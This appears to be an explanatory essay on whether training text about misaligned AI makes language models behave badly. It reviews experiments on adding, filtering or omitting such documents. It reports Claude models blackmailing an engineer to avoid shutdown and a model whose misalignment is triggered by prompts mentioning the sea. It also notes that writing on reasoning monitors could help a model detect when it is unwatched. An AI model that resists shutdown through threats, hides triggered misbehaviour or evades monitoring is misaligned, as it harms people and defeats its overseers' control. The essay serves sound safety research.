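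All four models then went through the same post-training, on examples of good conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one trained with extra documents about good behaviour did so 9% of the time. The model that had seen extra documents about bad behaviour now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggested that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added such documents only late in training, some of the harm lasted.

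The effects of post-training may also wear off. In an earlier write-up of *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers reported that further training on harmless material moved the models back towards the rates of bad behaviour they had shown after midtraining. Models trained on extra text about bad behaviour became worse, and those given only positive text became better. A company that adapts a model for an ordinary purpose could therefore bring back tendencies the model's developers thought they had removed.

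These are the best-controlled experiments on the question, but they have important limits. The researchers tested the models on single questions rather than long tasks, trained only one copy of each version, and did not use the heavy reinforcement learning now common at leading companies. Their post-training data dealt mainly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than deception or power-seeking. More thorough post-training against deception and power-seeking might have removed more of the difference between the models.

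Anthropic found signs of a similar effect in much larger models. In an earlier test, some Claude models had threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this was mainly due to a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, rather than to training that accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They thought that in unfamiliar situations the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining, probably including science fiction about untrustworthy AI. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

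They then trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AI characters who behaved well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment on smaller models, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed the blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

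The evidence that bad stories caused the problem is weaker than the evidence that good stories improve a model. Good stories could help even if bad stories were not the cause. Testing the cause would have required training a similar model without the science fiction, and Anthropic reported no such comparison. Tice and colleagues did remove such text from training data, but only for small models.

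*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites Evan Hubinger, who had by then moved from MIRI to Anthropic, as suggesting that the problem could become much worse once models think of themselves as superhuman AI. The internet has many accounts of helpful chatbots, but its accounts of superhuman AI are mostly grim.

### Not writing, filtering and adding better examples

A single author can do very little by staying silent. Tice and colleagues added five billion tokens of documents in pretraining, which raised the misalignment rate by six percentage points on the questions the documents covered. A 5,000-token essay is a millionth of that amount, so it would raise the rate by six millionths of a point if the effect were proportional to the amount of text. The effect may not be proportional, and an essay that names a particular model might have more influence on that model's successors. But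 even if every safety researcher stopped writing, there would still be novels and films about misaligned AI.

Silence would also make the danger harder to discuss. A commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* expected people to use Turner's idea as an easy way to dismiss pessimists, by claiming that their speculation was the real problem. Another thought that writers should at least try to stop AI companies from collecting their pages, though no method is foolproof.

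Filtering leaves the job to the companies that choose the training data. The AI Futures Project preferred this to asking people to stop writing, and filtering did reduce misalignment in the small models before post-training. But a reader of *Alignment Pretraining* objected that the filtered documents also contain much of the text explaining why an AI's action is bad. A model trained without accounts of cheating may cheat less often at first, but may also be less able to recognise and correct the habit if training happens to reward it.

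There is a stronger case for filtering some technical material. Tice and colleagues gave the example of detailed writing about how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model work out when it is not being monitored. This is closer to an ordinary information hazard, except that an AI system, rather than a person, might misuse the information. Researchers still need to read and criticise such work, so keeping it out of training data is better than not publishing it, provided that companies cooperate.

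In the experiments, adding text about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment far more than filtering did, and doing both worked about as well as adding text alone. The benefit was nearly as large when the researchers added the text only near the end of pretraining, so a company doesn't have to train a new model from scratch. The average score on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

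Good examples in training data can also hide a problem. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes a model trained on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. It behaved well in general but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea. A developer who tested it on other subjects would have thought it was safe. Tice and colleagues also found that their extra documents did not stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after narrow training on bad behaviour.

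The best remedy so far also depends on people writing about how AI could go wrong. Many of the helpful documents described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it, so somebody first had to think of the action. The researchers based their scenarios on published safety writing and said their paper would not have existed without essays by Turner and three others about how language models pick up a character from text.
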